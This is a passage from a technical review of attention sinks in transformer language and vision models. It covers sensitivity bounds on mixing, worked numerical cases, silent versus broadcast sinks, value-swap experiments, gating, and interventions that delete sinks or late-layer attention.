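Dispersed attention can also be uneven. With a $\delta$ of 5.82, the largest weight in a row can be 337 times the smallest, however long the text is. The theorem therefore does not support the claim that late-layer tokens draw equally on everything before them, and it applies to early layers as much as to late ones. In a BERT-like model without residual connections, one fully dispersed layer would make all later layers disperse as well. Veličković and colleagues point out that this does not follow with residual connections or a causal mask, because the tokens stay different.

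### The sensitivity bound

To connect sinks with mixing, Barbero and colleagues ask how much a small change to token $j$ at the bottom of the stack can alter the vector of a later token $i$ at the top. They derive an upper bound. In the notation used here, it is

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial h_i^{L}}{\partial h_j^{0}} \right\rVert \;\le\; C^{L} \sum_{\text{paths } j\to i} \bar A^{L}_{i,k_{L-1}} \cdots \bar A^{2}_{k_2,k_1}\,\bar A^{1}_{k_1,j}, \qquad \bar A^{l}_{ab} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} A^{l,h}_{ab} + \mathbb{1}[a=b]$$

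The left side is the sensitivity of the later token to the earlier one. On the right, $C$ is the largest factor by which any layer can magnify a change, and it applies once in each of the $L$ layers. A path lists which token holds the change after each layer ($k_1$, $k_2$ and so on). In each layer, the change can stay at the same token or move to a later one.

The factor $\bar A^{l}_{ab}$ is the strength of one such step, from token $b$ to token $a$ in layer $l$. It is the total attention from $a$ to $b$ across all $H$ heads, plus 1 if $a$ and $b$ are the same token, because the residual stream carries the change forward. The bound multiplies the strengths along each path and adds the products over all paths. Two tokens 100 positions apart in a ten-layer model have about four trillion paths between them.

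Barbero and colleagues' theorem gives the residual term as $1/H$, but their proof adds $1/H$ for each of the $H$ heads, which comes to 1. The mismatch is probably a notation error, and it disappears when there is only one head.

Lee explains that researchers use similar bounds to study over-squashing in graph neural networks, which pass information along the links of a graph. Over-squashing is the loss of information when a network forces too much of it into a vector of fixed size. Low sensitivity is a sign of this problem because it means that distant information no longer gets through, whereas Barbero and colleagues treat high sensitivity as the problem. A sink that makes tokens less sensitive to one another would therefore reduce over-mixing but could make over-squashing worse. Whether this helps the model depends on whether it needed the information that the sink holds back.

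### A worked case

Suppose each layer has one head, $C$ is 1, and a token attends equally to 100 earlier tokens. Each layer then passes on 0.01 of a change in any one of them. If a sink takes 0.8 of the weight, the 100 tokens share the remaining 0.2, and each layer passes on only 0.002.

Over ten layers, we can start by counting only the paths with a single jump. The jump can happen in any of the ten layers, and in the other nine the change stays in place at full strength. These paths add up to about 0.1 without the sink and 0.02 with it. Paths through the sink add nothing, because the first token cannot receive information from any other token.

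The sink makes a much larger difference over paths with several jumps. If every token divides its attention in this way, each layer without a sink doubles the total influence on a token, because the token keeps its own vector (1) and adds a full share from others (1). With the sink, each layer multiplies the total by only 1.2.

| Influence on one token | Even attention | 80% on a sink |
|---|---|---|
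| From one earlier token, in one layer | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| From one earlier token, over ten layers, single jumps only | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| From itself and all other ordinary tokens, single jumps only | 11 | 3 |
| From itself and all other ordinary tokens, all paths | 1,024 | 6.2 |

In both cases, the token's own starting vector contributes 1 unit to the total, which is about 0.1 per cent with even attention and 16 per cent with the sink. The sink slows mixing a great deal but does not stop it, since more than four fifths of the total still comes from other tokens.

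The case also shows why Barbero and colleagues expect stronger sinks in deeper models. For the total to stay at 6.2 over 20 layers instead of ten, the sink would have to take about 90 per cent of the weight. As predicted, the deeper Llama 3.1 models have a larger share of strong sinks, but they also have more heads in each layer, so depth may not be the cause.

Barbero and colleagues also expect longer training texts to lead to more sinks, and they found this in small training runs. The prediction depends on the separate argument that long texts disperse attention, because it does not follow from the bound alone. If attention is spread evenly over 1,000 tokens instead of 100, it passes on only 0.001 from each, but the total still doubles in every layer.

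A model could also limit mixing without any sinks, by making the outputs of its attention blocks small. If they were a tenth as large as in the worked case, evenly spread attention would multiply the total by 1.1 per layer, which is less than the 1.2 with the sink. The theory is therefore a case against strong even mixing in every layer, but it allows weak even mixing. Csordás and colleagues measured small attention outputs in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, which suggests that models limit mixing partly in this way. A sink adds a separate gate for each token, as described earlier.

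### What massive activations add

The worked case assumes that the sink has no information to pass on. This is true of a start marker, but a full stop acting as a sink could pass on information about the text before it.

*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* argues that massive activations limit mixing between the sink and ordinary tokens, and that sinks limit mixing among ordinary tokens. This fits the finding that a massive activation makes a token's normalised vector nearly constant.

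The paper also reports that when researchers suppress massive activations completely, removing the sink token's value vector can bring the sinks back. We would expect this on the paper's account, because a sink without a value vector has nothing to spread and needs no spike to make it constant. The theory also explains how architectural changes such as gates and extra normalisation layers can remove massive activations while largely preserving sinks.

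### What the bound leaves out

This upper bound limits how much one token can influence another but does not measure the actual influence. It applies the largest magnification found in any layer to every layer and adds up the paths as if their effects never cancelled, so the actual influence could be far smaller, with or without a sink. The sink could also lower the bound much more than it lowers the influence. Barbero and colleagues therefore also tested Gemma 7B directly and found that changing one word altered the other tokens' vectors more when they removed the start marker.

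The derivation also treats the attention weights as fixed. In a real model, changing a token's vector also changes its queries and keys, and therefore the weights. Barbero and colleagues leave out the derivatives through the softmax to keep the result readable, so the formula is not strictly an upper bound for a real transformer.

The omission matters most for the heads that sinks are supposed to explain. Suppose a head gives the sink 80 per cent of its weight at some token, and a change in the text lowers the sink's score there by 1. The sink's share falls to 60 per cent and the other tokens' share doubles to 40 per cent, so the head writes about twice as much of the context into that token, although no value vector has changed. The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B, described earlier, is a more extreme example.

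### Tasks that require a sink

Another argument for sinks does not depend on depth. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that even a single-layer model needs a sink for certain tasks. The task in the proof imitates heads that are idle most of the time. Each sequence contains a start marker, one trigger token at a random position, and other tokens with random content. The model has to output the average of all tokens so far, except the start marker, at the trigger and zero everywhere else.

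The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the model gives ordinary tokens a noticeable share of its attention at a position where it should output zero. Because their content is random, the output can be reliably close to zero only if the value matrix maps many of these tokens to nearly zero. But computing the average at the trigger requires the content of these same tokens. To output zero without losing that content, the model must put its attention weight on the start marker whenever there is no trigger. As the model's worst error approaches zero, this weight approaches one.

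Ran-Milo also constructs a model with ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and does not make the weights add up to one. This model solves the task perfectly and gives the start marker no weight outside the trigger position, so the sink results from softmax and not from the task alone.

The theorem covers only a model consisting of one attention head, on sequences of a fixed length, and it requires a very small error on every possible input. It also assumes random content, which prevents the head from writing nothing by having values cancel out, the other method Fesser and colleagues describe. In a language model, values follow regular patterns and several heads write into each token, so cancellation remains possible. For models with several layers, Ran-Milo proves only that at least one layer has a strong sink at one or more positions. In a trained model with four layers of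 four heads, one head in the last layer gave the start marker almost no weight, while others had strong sinks.

The theorem allows a sink head to mix broadly at some positions. At the trigger, the model has to take an even average of everything before it. In Ran-Milo's sequences of 16 tokens, this happens at only one position, so the head can still count as a strong sink on average. Late heads of this kind could gather a summary of the whole text at a few selected tokens, and this would not show up in a sink rate.

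### Does the benefit explain the sinks?

The models share most of their architecture, so a common side effect of it would be as widespread as sinks are. Barbero and colleagues therefore cannot conclude that sinks must do something important just because they are so widespread and arise through training.

*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* provides evidence for such a side effect. It separates three features of the first position: the start marker, the position encoding, and the causal mask, which forces the first token to attend only to itself. Swapping the start marker with the token at position 16 in Llama 2 7B gave position 16 a sink rate of 76 per cent, but the first position, now holding an ordinary token, still had a rate of 92 per cent. Giving the first token's key a different position code did not substantially reduce the sink rate in any of five models. Forcing later tokens to attend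 only to themselves did produce sinks at their positions, as described earlier.

The paper suggests that the trigger is the unmixed value vector that results from self-attention, rather than self-attention itself. To test this, it uses texts that repeat one token, so that every token receives an unmixed value even when attention spreads over many positions. In Llama 3.2 3B, massive activations appeared at every position. With a different token inserted near the start, sinks and massive activations remained before that token but subsided after it. The effect was consistent in three of the five models, but in Mistral 7B and Pythia 1B it was weaker and depended on the tokens used.

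These experiments explain much of why the *first* token becomes the sink, without assuming any benefit. They cover only models with rotary position encoding, and they don't explain why training gave the early layers weights that turn an unmixed value into a spike. The reason could still be that this limits over-mixing, or that it has some other benefit. Shangwen Sun and colleagues, for example, argue that sinks steer individual heads toward short-range dependencies. They also argue that sinks and massive activations occur together largely because current models normalise vectors before each block.

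Softmax may not fully explain sinks either. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports a similar pull toward the first token in Mamba, which uses a recurrence instead of softmax attention. The first token's share rises steadily with depth, and the token dominates nearly all others in the final layers. Ran-Milo, by contrast, cites earlier work as showing that Mamba-based models have no sinks. The two papers may be measuring different things, since researchers have to reconstruct Mamba's attention scores from its recurrence. If the pull is real, a first-token sink can arise without softmax's requirement that weights add up to one.

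Comparing models that differ only in depth, with the same width, number of heads per layer and training data, could distinguish the over-mixing account from these alternatives. If models learn sinks to limit mixing, the deeper models should develop stronger sinks. The no-op account predicts sinks even in a single layer and gives no reason for them to strengthen with depth.

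## Controlled tasks and value swaps: a silent sink or a shared message

Heads that do opposite things can produce the same bright column in an attention map. A silent sink has a value vector close to zero and leaves the residual stream almost unchanged, while a broadcast sink adds a sizeable vector to every token that attends to it. Only a broadcast sink could give tokens the common summary described in claim (b). Fesser and colleagues trained small models on one task for each kind of sink, then looked for both kinds in large vision transformers.

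### One task for each kind of sink

In the task for silent sinks, a single head receives 32 random vectors. For each token, it must output either the token's own vector or zero, depending on which side of a fixed plane the vector lies. In Fesser and colleagues' runs, the tokens that needed a zero output came to attend to one token, whose value vector shrank toward zero. This sink formed fastest when about half the tokens needed a zero output, and more slowly when few did. As in Ran-Milo's task, the random content makes it hard to produce a zero output by making values cancel, so the result doesn't show that language models avoid cancellation.

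The model for the broadcast-sink task has two layers with one head each. The source in each sequence is the token whose vector extends furthest in a fixed direction, so its position varies. Every token must output its own vector plus a rotated copy of the source's vector. The trained model gave the source 93 per cent of its attention in layer 1 and 97 per cent in layer 2.

Fesser and colleagues then kept the attention weights fixed and replaced the sink's value vector. In a separate test, they removed the attention to the sink and rescaled the other weights. The table gives the mean squared error on each task. The figures for the silent sink come from a variant of the task that reserves one fixed token as a possible sink.

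| Change | Silent sink | Broadcast sink in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0.048 |
| Sink's value set to zero | 0.019 | 3.073 |
| Sink's value from another sequence | 0.019 | 1.949 |
| Ordinary value from another sequence | 0.500 | 2.013 |
| Attention to the sink removed | 0.144 | 2.269 |

The silent sink's value vector was about 125 times shorter than the others, so setting it to zero made no difference. Replacing it with an ordinary value was very harmful, because tokens that needed no update gave the sink 99 per cent of their attention. Swapping in the sink's value from another sequence is uninformative here, because the reserved token is identical in every sequence.

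In the broadcast task, the same swap raises the error to 1.949 because the tokens receive the wrong message. It also lowers the error relative to the answer that the other sequence's source would require, from 1.914 to 0.230, so the model has delivered that sequence's message to every token. Swapping in an ordinary value from the other sequence raises the original error about as much but doesn't bring the output closer to the other sequence's answer.

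Layer 1 gave a different result, although its attention map looks much the same. Setting the source's value to zero in layer 1 raised the error to 4.365, more than in layer 2, but swapping in another sequence's source hardly moved the output toward the other message. The layer-1 sink was essential to the computation but did not carry the message. A rise in error after removing a sink is therefore weak evidence that the sink passes on information about the input.

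### How to recognise each kind

Fesser and colleagues derive two measurements from these tasks. The simpler one is the length of the sink's value vector relative to the other value vectors in the same head. Suppose every token in some group gives the sink at least $1-\epsilon$ of its weight, the head's output for these tokens is never longer than $\delta$, and no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$. Then

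$$\lVert v_s\rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

If $V_{\max}=1$, the output is at most 0.05 and the sink weight is at least 0.9, then the sink's value can be no longer than 0.17, because the other tokens have too little weight to cancel a longer one. At a sink weight of 0.5, the limit rises to 1.1, which is too loose to rule anything out. A head that only just passes the usual sink-rate threshold of 0.3 could therefore be silent even if its sink has a value of ordinary length.

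The other measurement is the stable rank of the update $U$, a matrix whose rows are the vectors that attention adds to the tokens:

$$\mathrm{sr}(U) = \frac{\lVert U\rVert_F^2}{\lVert U\rVert_2^2}$$

The stable rank divides the total energy of the update by its energy along the strongest direction. It equals 1 if every token receives a multiple of the same vector, and 10 if the energy is spread equally over ten directions. A value vector of ordinary length together with a stable rank near 1 indicates a broadcast sink. But a vector that is the same for every input also gives a stable rank of 1, so these measurements cannot distinguish a summary of the input from a constant.

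### Value swaps in vision transformers

Vision transformers cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. Many also add a special [CLS] token, whose final vector represents the whole image. Without a causal mask, any token can collect information from the entire image.

In DINOv2-Giant, a large model of this type, Fesser and colleagues found both kinds of sink. Sinks in the early and middle layers mostly had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. In the deeper layers, many had value vectors of ordinary length and updates with a stable rank near 1. The sinks also moved from [CLS] in the early layers to image patches in the deeper ones. A version of the model with four extra register tokens placed most of its sinks on those tokens instead. Most were silent, and a smaller group were broadcast sinks.

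The value swaps count against the idea that late layers send a global state to all tokens, although the earlier results fit it. In these swaps, Fesser and colleagues changed the sinks' values and measured how much the patches' vectors changed in the final layer.

| Change | Silent sinks | Broadcast sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Value set to zero | little change | large change |
| Head's average sink value | little change | much less change than with an ordinary value |
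| Sink value from another image | little change | much less change than with an ordinary value |
| Ordinary value | large change | large change |
| Attention to the sink removed | large change | large change |

The model needs the vector that a broadcast sink adds, but which image the vector comes from matters much less, whereas in the toy task the same swap replaced the message at every token. Most of the shared message in the tested heads is therefore closer to a learned constant than to a summary of the image. A small part could depend on the image, since the swap did have some effect. Claim (b) requires a vector that varies with the input, so this result supports it only weakly, even in models where the sink can attend to the whole image.

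### Why the same addition keeps tokens apart

When two tokens receive the same vector $c$, it drops out of their difference:

$$(h_i + c) - (h_j + c) = h_i - h_j$$

The average of all tokens also moves by $c$, so each token's distance from the average stays the same. A broadcast sink can therefore write a long vector into every token without over-mixing. If mixing moved every token halfway toward the average, by contrast, the differences between tokens would halve.

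In practice, the attention weight on a sink varies from token to token. If the weight is 0.9 for one token and 0.8 for another, the difference between the two tokens changes by a tenth of the sink's value vector, plus whatever the other tokens contribute. Fesser and colleagues prove a bound on how much this variation can increase the spread of the tokens. The bound depends on how much the weights on the sink vary.

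Normalisation can still make the tokens look alike. Take two vectors of length 1 at right angles, and add to both a vector of length 3 that is at right angles to each. Their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.9. After the next block rescales them to a standard length, the distance between them is less than a third of what it would have been without the addition. Later weights can recover the difference by removing the common direction. High cosine similarity among late-layer tokens is therefore poor evidence that attention has averaged them together.

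Adding a constant also doesn't help a linear probe separate true answers from false ones, because it shifts the vectors of both by the same amount.

### What happened when models got a gate

If heads use silent sinks because softmax gives them no simpler way to write nothing, giving heads a direct way to switch off should make those sinks unnecessary. Fesser and colleagues trained vision transformers with a gate that multiplies each channel of the attention output by a learned number between 0 and 1. They also tested a global pathway, which computes one weighted average of all tokens and adds it to every token through a separate gate. To encourage the model to use this pathway, they penalised the part of the attention output that all tokens share.

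| Model | Silent sinks per image | Broadcast sinks per image | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.25 | 0.09 | 60.2% |
| With gate | 0.00 | 3.80 | 61.0% |
| With global pathway and penalty | 0.00 | 0.04 | 54.9% |
| With all three | 0.03 | 0.53 | 60.6% |

The gate removed the silent sinks and raised the number of broadcast sinks about fortyfold. Fesser and colleagues conclude that the gate took over silencing heads and shifted shared computation toward broadcast sinks. The fall to 0.53 with the global pathway fits this conclusion, since the pathway gives the model another way to send a common vector. In the toy broadcast task, the message stayed in attention when they added only the pathway. When they also added the penalty, it moved to the pathway with almost no change in error.

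The count may overstate the rise in broadcast sinks because it classifies a sink by the length of its value vector, while the gate acts later, on the head's output. A gated head can attend to a token with a value vector of ordinary length and still write almost nothing. Some of the 3.80 broadcast sinks could therefore be in heads that the gate silences, which makes a short value vector unnecessary. Measuring each head's output after the gate would show how many are.

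The numbers are also small. Even the model with a gate has broadcast sinks in only about 1 per cent of the 368 heads counted per image. Fesser and colleagues trained each of the four models only once, and the models with the global pathway also started training with a different scaling of their layers. Under a stricter rule, which requires every token to give the sink at least half its attention, the standard model has only 0.02 silent sinks per image, so the gate has almost none to remove. Broadcast sinks still increase under this rule, from 0.02 to 1.56 per image.

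### Catch, tag and release

In *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features*, Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025) make the most developed case that sinks in language models carry information. They propose that a sink "catches" the attention of later tokens, "tags" them by adding a common vector, and "releases" them into the residual stream, where later layers find them by their tags. This explains why a text can have several sinks, which would be unnecessary if sinks only allowed a head to write nothing. They apply their account to sinks on later tokens, and suggest that earlier explanations are right about the first token.

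Their main example is a head in layer 3 of Phi-3 Medium with two sinks. When they reduced the head's outputs to a few main directions, the tokens fell into groups by which sink they attended to. The tokens' vectors at layer 17 formed similar groups. Both layers are in the first half of the model, so the example shows an early addition that persists in the residual stream, much like the word "dishonest" in the construction described at the start. It doesn't require broad attention in the late layers.

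Zhang and colleagues also build a two-layer, causally masked model that uses tags to solve a small task. Each sequence contains numbers and one separator, and the model must return the average of the numbers after the separator. Every token has two channels, one for its number and one for its tag. The tag starts at −1 for numbers and at $-s$ for the separator. The table shows the steps for one sequence with $s=10$.

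| | 0.5 | 0.3 | separator | 0.2 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag at the start | −1 | −1 | −10 | −1 | −1 |
| Added by layer 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Tag after layer 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

In layer 1, the tokens after the separator give it over 99.9 per cent of their attention and receive its value. In layer 2, the last token attends almost equally to the two tokens with a high tag and returns 0.3, the correct average. The output approaches the exact average as $s$ grows.

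The separator's value is the same in every sequence, so it conveys information about the text only through which tokens receive it. A constant sink can therefore carry information through the attention pattern, even if swapping its value between texts would change nothing. In this task, though, the tag marks a token's place in the sequence, not a property of the whole text. The layer-2 step does draw evenly, but only at a single token and over a selected segment.

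Zhang and colleagues state that the averaging task makes this mechanism necessary. Their theorem shows only that a model with these particular weights solves the task, so other solutions remain possible.

They also compressed Phi-3 Medium by half with three methods, only one of which preserves the simple, low-rank part of the weight matrices that they believe produces the sinks. In a head in layer 36, only that method kept all the sinks. On the MMLU exam, the three compressed models performed similarly without worked examples, but the one with intact sinks gained more when given up to five. Tags that separate one example from the next would explain this, but so would many other things, because compression changes the whole model and not just its sinks.

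*Attention Sinks*, the later NeurIPS 2025 version, adds a result closer to a response-level state. Probing showed that the tags carry meaningful information, such as whether a statement is true. The paper also reports that in reasoning models the mechanism involves more heads and accounts for more of the variation among token vectors. If a full stop records whether the sentence before it is true and adds this to the tokens that follow, it gives part of the text a common summary. The probe result makes this possible but doesn't show that later layers use the information.

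### Putting context into the first token

*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* also removed single heads from Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that handles images and sound as well as text. Two heads that gave the sink similar shares of their attention had opposite effects on an audio-visual benchmark. Removing the one that gave it 76 per cent raised the score by 1.4 points, while removing the one that gave it 78 per cent lowered the score by 3.9 points.

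The paper then tested whether sinks could carry context by lifting the causal mask for the sink tokens, from the layer where sinks first appear almost to the top of the stack. Accuracy rose by only 0.09 to 0.25 points in four comparisons, and the head outputs at the sink positions stayed nearly identical until the last layer. We would expect this if a massive activation already dominates the sink's vector. The change mentioned earlier, turning head outputs toward the sink's value vector, raised three scores by 0.3 to 0.7 points, which suggests that the vector acts more as a useful constant than as a summary of the input.

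Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *BOS Summary*, had more success with a smaller change. They let the start marker attend to the whole prompt in a single layer while the model reads it, and leave every other layer and token as usual. In each of the four vision-language models they tested, accuracy averaged over four benchmarks was 1.2 to 1.7 points higher than with ordinary step-by-step prompting. The averages had standard deviations of about 0.7 to 1.5 points, so the consistency across models is more convincing than any single gain. They also report improvements for text-only models.

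The gain could come from a weaker sink alone rather than from the summary. Zhu and colleagues found that the altered start marker attracted less attention, which left more for the words and image patches of the prompt. Giving the start marker the context of an unrelated prompt, in the same layer, would separate the two explanations. Either way, the method depends on lifting the causal mask, so the result does not apply to the start marker of an unmodified model.

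A value of ordinary length does not prove that a token's message matters. In *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied a robot-control model that plans 50 actions at a time, with one token per action. The tokens for the first and last actions receive slightly more attention than an even share, and their values have ordinary length. Replacing the directions of these values with those from another scene lowered the robot's success rate by 3.2 to 7.2 points, whereas the same swap on two tokens inside the sequence lowered it by 28.4 points. The comparison somewhat favours the inner tokens, because the robot carries out only the first five actions of each plan and never reaches the last.

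The start marker in this model looks like a silent sink, with high attention and a short value vector. Yet setting its value to zero raised the success rate by 13.2 points in one run and 6.0 in another. In Llama 3.1 8B, Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that shrinking the first token's value made predictions worse. A short value vector can therefore help or hurt performance, and Zheng and colleagues are right that only an intervention can establish what a token does.

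### Delimiters in language models

In text models, it is still an open question whether later sinks such as full stops, which can attend to the text before them, pass on information about the response as a whole. To do so, a full stop would need a different value vector in, say, a true answer than in a false one. Massive activations make this difficult because normalisation shrinks everything else in the token's vector.

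The closest experiment to a value swap in a language model is by Mingjie Sun and colleagues, who replaced the massive activations in Llama 2 7B with their averages and found that perplexity didn't change. They left the spike tokens' other channels at their original values, so the experiment doesn't completely rule out a weak message in those channels. It also doesn't cover later full stops, which have no spike in that model.

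The finding about truth could be compatible with this result if the tags come from layers before the spike, from delimiters without a spike, or from heads whose choice of sink depends on whether the statement is true. The groups in Phi-3 Medium show that two sinks in the same text can supply different vectors, but each of these vectors could still be the same in every text. To test this, one could take pairs of texts that differ in a single decisive word, swap the values of the full stops that follow it while keeping the attention weights fixed, and check whether a truth probe's score on later tokens changes.

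Another experiment on language models suggests that constant sink vectors partly serve to maintain the sinks themselves. In the self-published study *Let That Sink In*, He and Liu (2025) halved the attention to the sink token in every layer, and the sink pattern disappeared. They conclude that tokens keep attending to the sink only if its value vector is repeatedly added to them. A broadcast sink would then have a function even if it carried no information about the text, though halving the attention also changes everything else that later layers receive.

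*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* connects sinks more directly to a state of the whole response. It trains a classifier to detect false answers from the largest average attention weights in each head, in four language models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. The strongest sink is almost always in the prompt and is usually the start marker, but weaker ones often lie in the answer, especially in maths problems. The classifier relies most on sinks with long value vectors. The paper acknowledges that this evidence is correlational. The classifier also uses attention weights averaged over the whole text, so its success doesn't show that a sink has passed information about whether the answer is true to any individual token.

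Sinks that form late may be the best candidates for carrying a message about the text, because their tokens have had many layers to collect context, but becoming a sink also removes much of what they could pass on. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* finds such sinks in 11 model families. They appear mostly in the middle layers, last for a varying number of layers, and draw less attention than the first token does. The feed-forward blocks that create them turn their vectors toward the direction of the first token's vector. The closer the alignment, the less of the collected context survives normalisation.

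## Interventions: removing the sink or the late attention

A value swap changes the value one token contributes but leaves the attention weights unchanged. Other experiments remove the sinks, or the attention in the late layers. If sinks limit mixing, information should travel further without them. If late layers spread a global state that every token needs, models should do badly at almost any task without late attention.

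### Deleting the start marker

Barbero and colleagues ran a paragraph about Shakespeare through Gemma 7B twice, changing "greatest" to "best" between runs. Both versions have the same number of tokens, so each vector in one has a counterpart in the other, and the distance between the two measures how much of the change has reached that token. The change altered the vectors much more when the researchers deleted the start marker. Attention also became much smoother in the four heads they plotted.

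Part of this effect follows directly from softmax. When the sink disappears, the other weights grow, as in the ferry example, so a changed word has more influence through every head that had relied on the marker.

The test would not work in every model. In Llama 2 7B, nearly any token in the first position develops a spike, so deleting the marker would probably turn the next token into the sink. Gemma 7B seems to depend on the marker itself. The small models that Barbero and colleagues trained with a marker always in first place also depended on it, and their loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56 without it.

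They also asked Gemma 7B to add longer and longer lists of numbers, and measured how far the token vectors in the final layer lay from their average. The vectors were more spread out with the marker than without it, and the gap grew as the lists got longer. The marker's own vector cannot explain the growing gap, because it is the same for every prompt. But the other vectors may have been longer when the marker was present, which would move them apart without making their directions more distinct.

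### Preventing the spike

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues left the start marker in the text and removed its massive activation. In Llama 3 8B, they only had to zero the first layer's feed-forward output for the marker, leaving the rest of the layer unchanged. The marker's vector then stayed within twice the length of the other tokens' vectors, instead of growing to about a hundred times their length. The sink rate, normally between 0.85 and 1.0, fell to zero throughout the stack.

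Other models needed more deletions (two layers in Qwen2 7B and four in Pythia 410M) because their spikes build up in stages. In Pythia 410M, the group also capped the marker's largest values. Lower caps generally weakened the sinks, though less predictably than they reduced compression. The group acknowledges that the sinks sometimes survived even when compression disappeared.

The Llama 3 result is strong evidence that the spike causes the sinks in that model, since the intervention changes only one contribution to one token. It is weaker evidence about mixing, because the sink rate, the compression of the hidden states and the length of the marker's vector do not show how far the effect of changing a word would spread. They also do not show whether the model can still predict text. Mingjie Sun and colleagues found that setting the massive activations to zero ruined Llama 2 7B, so the intervention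 may well have damaged Llama 3 8B too.

### More mixing or a damaged model

Both interventions run a model under conditions it wasn't trained in. Its heads learned their queries and keys on texts where a sink took most of the attention weight. Without the sink, the next layer receives vectors unlike any in training. Attention may then become smooth because the scores no longer pick out the right tokens, and the effect of changing one word may spread because the whole computation has become unstable.

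Gentler ways of removing sinks also do harm, as shown earlier by the audio-visual models in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*. Shi and colleagues added gates that suppress sinks to Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B during fine-tuning, and these models did worse than ones adapted with the team's own method. They suggest that gates work well when a model is trained with them from the start, but can disrupt what an already trained model has learned.

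A control experiment could help to separate the two explanations: damage Gemma 7B in a way that leaves the sinks intact, until its loss matches its loss without the start marker, and then repeat the Shakespeare test. If the effect of the changed word spread just as far, the wider spread would be a symptom of damage. Under either explanation, the smooth attention appears only after the start marker is deleted, so it is not evidence that the intact model spreads its attention evenly.

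### Upper layers without the earlier tokens

The second kind of intervention leaves the lower layers intact and takes away what the upper layers can read. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, tried this on four models with 6 or 7 billion parameters and 32 layers each. At a chosen layer, they altered the vectors of all tokens except the current one, whose vector the model uses to predict the next word. They did so in two ways:

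- They froze the vectors, so that all higher layers attended to the version from the chosen layer.
- They replaced the vectors with noise of the same length, either by shuffling each vector's channels or by drawing new values at random.

In a third test, they skipped the attention blocks from the chosen layer upward. The table gives the approximate layer from which each change did little or no harm.

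| Task and model | Frozen vectors | Noise | No attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital cities, three models | 15 | 20 to 25 | 20 to 25 |
| Reading comprehension, Llama 2 7B | 18 to 20 | 25 to 27 | 27 |
| Reading comprehension, Mistral-7B | 30 | never | never |
| One-digit arithmetic, Llemma-7B | 16 | 29 | never |

Freezing is the mildest change, because late heads can still attend to every earlier token, though they use an older version of its vector. Models tolerate freezing, which shows that the earlier tokens need little further processing, but late attention may still be necessary.

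Noise is a harsher test than it seems because it also alters the start marker. Shuffling the marker's channels moves its massive activations to the wrong places, and drawing new values removes them. Either way, the marker probably stops working as a sink, which may be part of the reason noise did harm in some cases. In other cases, such as capital cities in the upper third of the stack, noise did no harm, so the late layers evidently needed neither the content of the earlier tokens nor the sink.

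Skipping attention reduced arithmetic accuracy to chance in all cases. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz suggest that every token of a sum matters to the answer, so the model has to use attention through the top layers. This may be right, but it fits poorly with the noise result, because noise in the last few layers should have been just as harmful if they had to attend to the digits. A token surrounded by noise can still attend to itself, whereas a skipped attention block adds nothing, so the collapse may come partly from losing an update that later layers depend on.

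Another experiment replaced the vector of "Italy" in the question "What is the capital of Italy?" with the vector of "France" from a different prompt. When the swap was made below a certain layer, the models answered "Paris". When it was made in the upper third of the stack, they still answered "Rome", because the current token already held the information about the country needed for the answer. If late attention had kept spreading information from the country to the other tokens, the swap would have changed the answer at any depth.

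### The prompt and the answer

Work on making models faster has since refined this result. *POP* (2026) measured each layer's importance separately for reading a prompt and for writing the answer. The deepest layers were nearly redundant for the prompt tokens but critical for the token the model was about to predict from. *Probe and Skip* (2026) found the same division within attention. Not updating almost all context tokens in the deep attention blocks had little effect, but not updating the last token did significant harm. The paper concludes that deep attention mainly gathers earlier information into the last token. This is close to the reverse of spreading, which would have to update all the tokens.

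Csordás and colleagues found evidence for the same conclusion in a much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, where skipping late layers at earlier positions hardly affected predictions at later ones.

All of these experiments altered models that had not been trained with the change. *Shallow Prefill, Deep Decoding* (Oh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by fine-tuning the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with the change in place, on 178,502 examples. The model processed the prompt only in the first 24 of its 32 layers. Answer tokens still passed through all 32 layers, but in the top eight they could attend only to one another. In a second version, they could also attend to the start marker.

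| What answer tokens can attend to in the top eight layers | Average score on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The whole prompt and earlier answer tokens | 51.4 |
| Earlier answer tokens only | 49.1 |
| Earlier answer tokens and the start marker | 51.2 |

The marker's vector contains no information about the rest of the prompt, so the 2.1 points it restores cannot come from information about the question. Oh and colleagues attribute the loss without the marker to instability when the upper layers have very few tokens to attend to. Without the marker, the first answer token can attend only to itself, so every head in those layers must write that token's value at full strength. The marker also suppressed the model's repetitive loops. This is some of the best evidence that a sink is useful even when it carries no information about the text.

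The result also limits how much a global state could depend on late attention to the prompt. With the marker available, the model did almost as well when the top quarter of its layers could attend to nothing else in the prompt. But the answer tokens could still exchange information in those layers, and the effect varied by task. When the top 16 layers could not attend to the prompt, maths scores dropped sharply, while coding scores stayed close to those of the full model.

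Model families also differ in how well they tolerate such cuts. *RidgeFill* (2026) compares methods that skip late layers for prompt tokens. In one comparison, the loss on new tokens stayed within 0.05 of the exact value in two Qwen models but rose by 1.006 in a Llama model, which makes perplexity about 2.7 times as high. At half depth, the increase in the Llama model was only 0.085. *RidgeFill* also notes that the long-context evaluation in *POP* includes two question-answering tasks but no needle tests, which hide one fact in a long text and ask the model to find it. If a model used late attention only for occasional, precise retrievals, it could do well on most benchmarks after that attention was removed but still fail a needle test.

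### Silencing single heads

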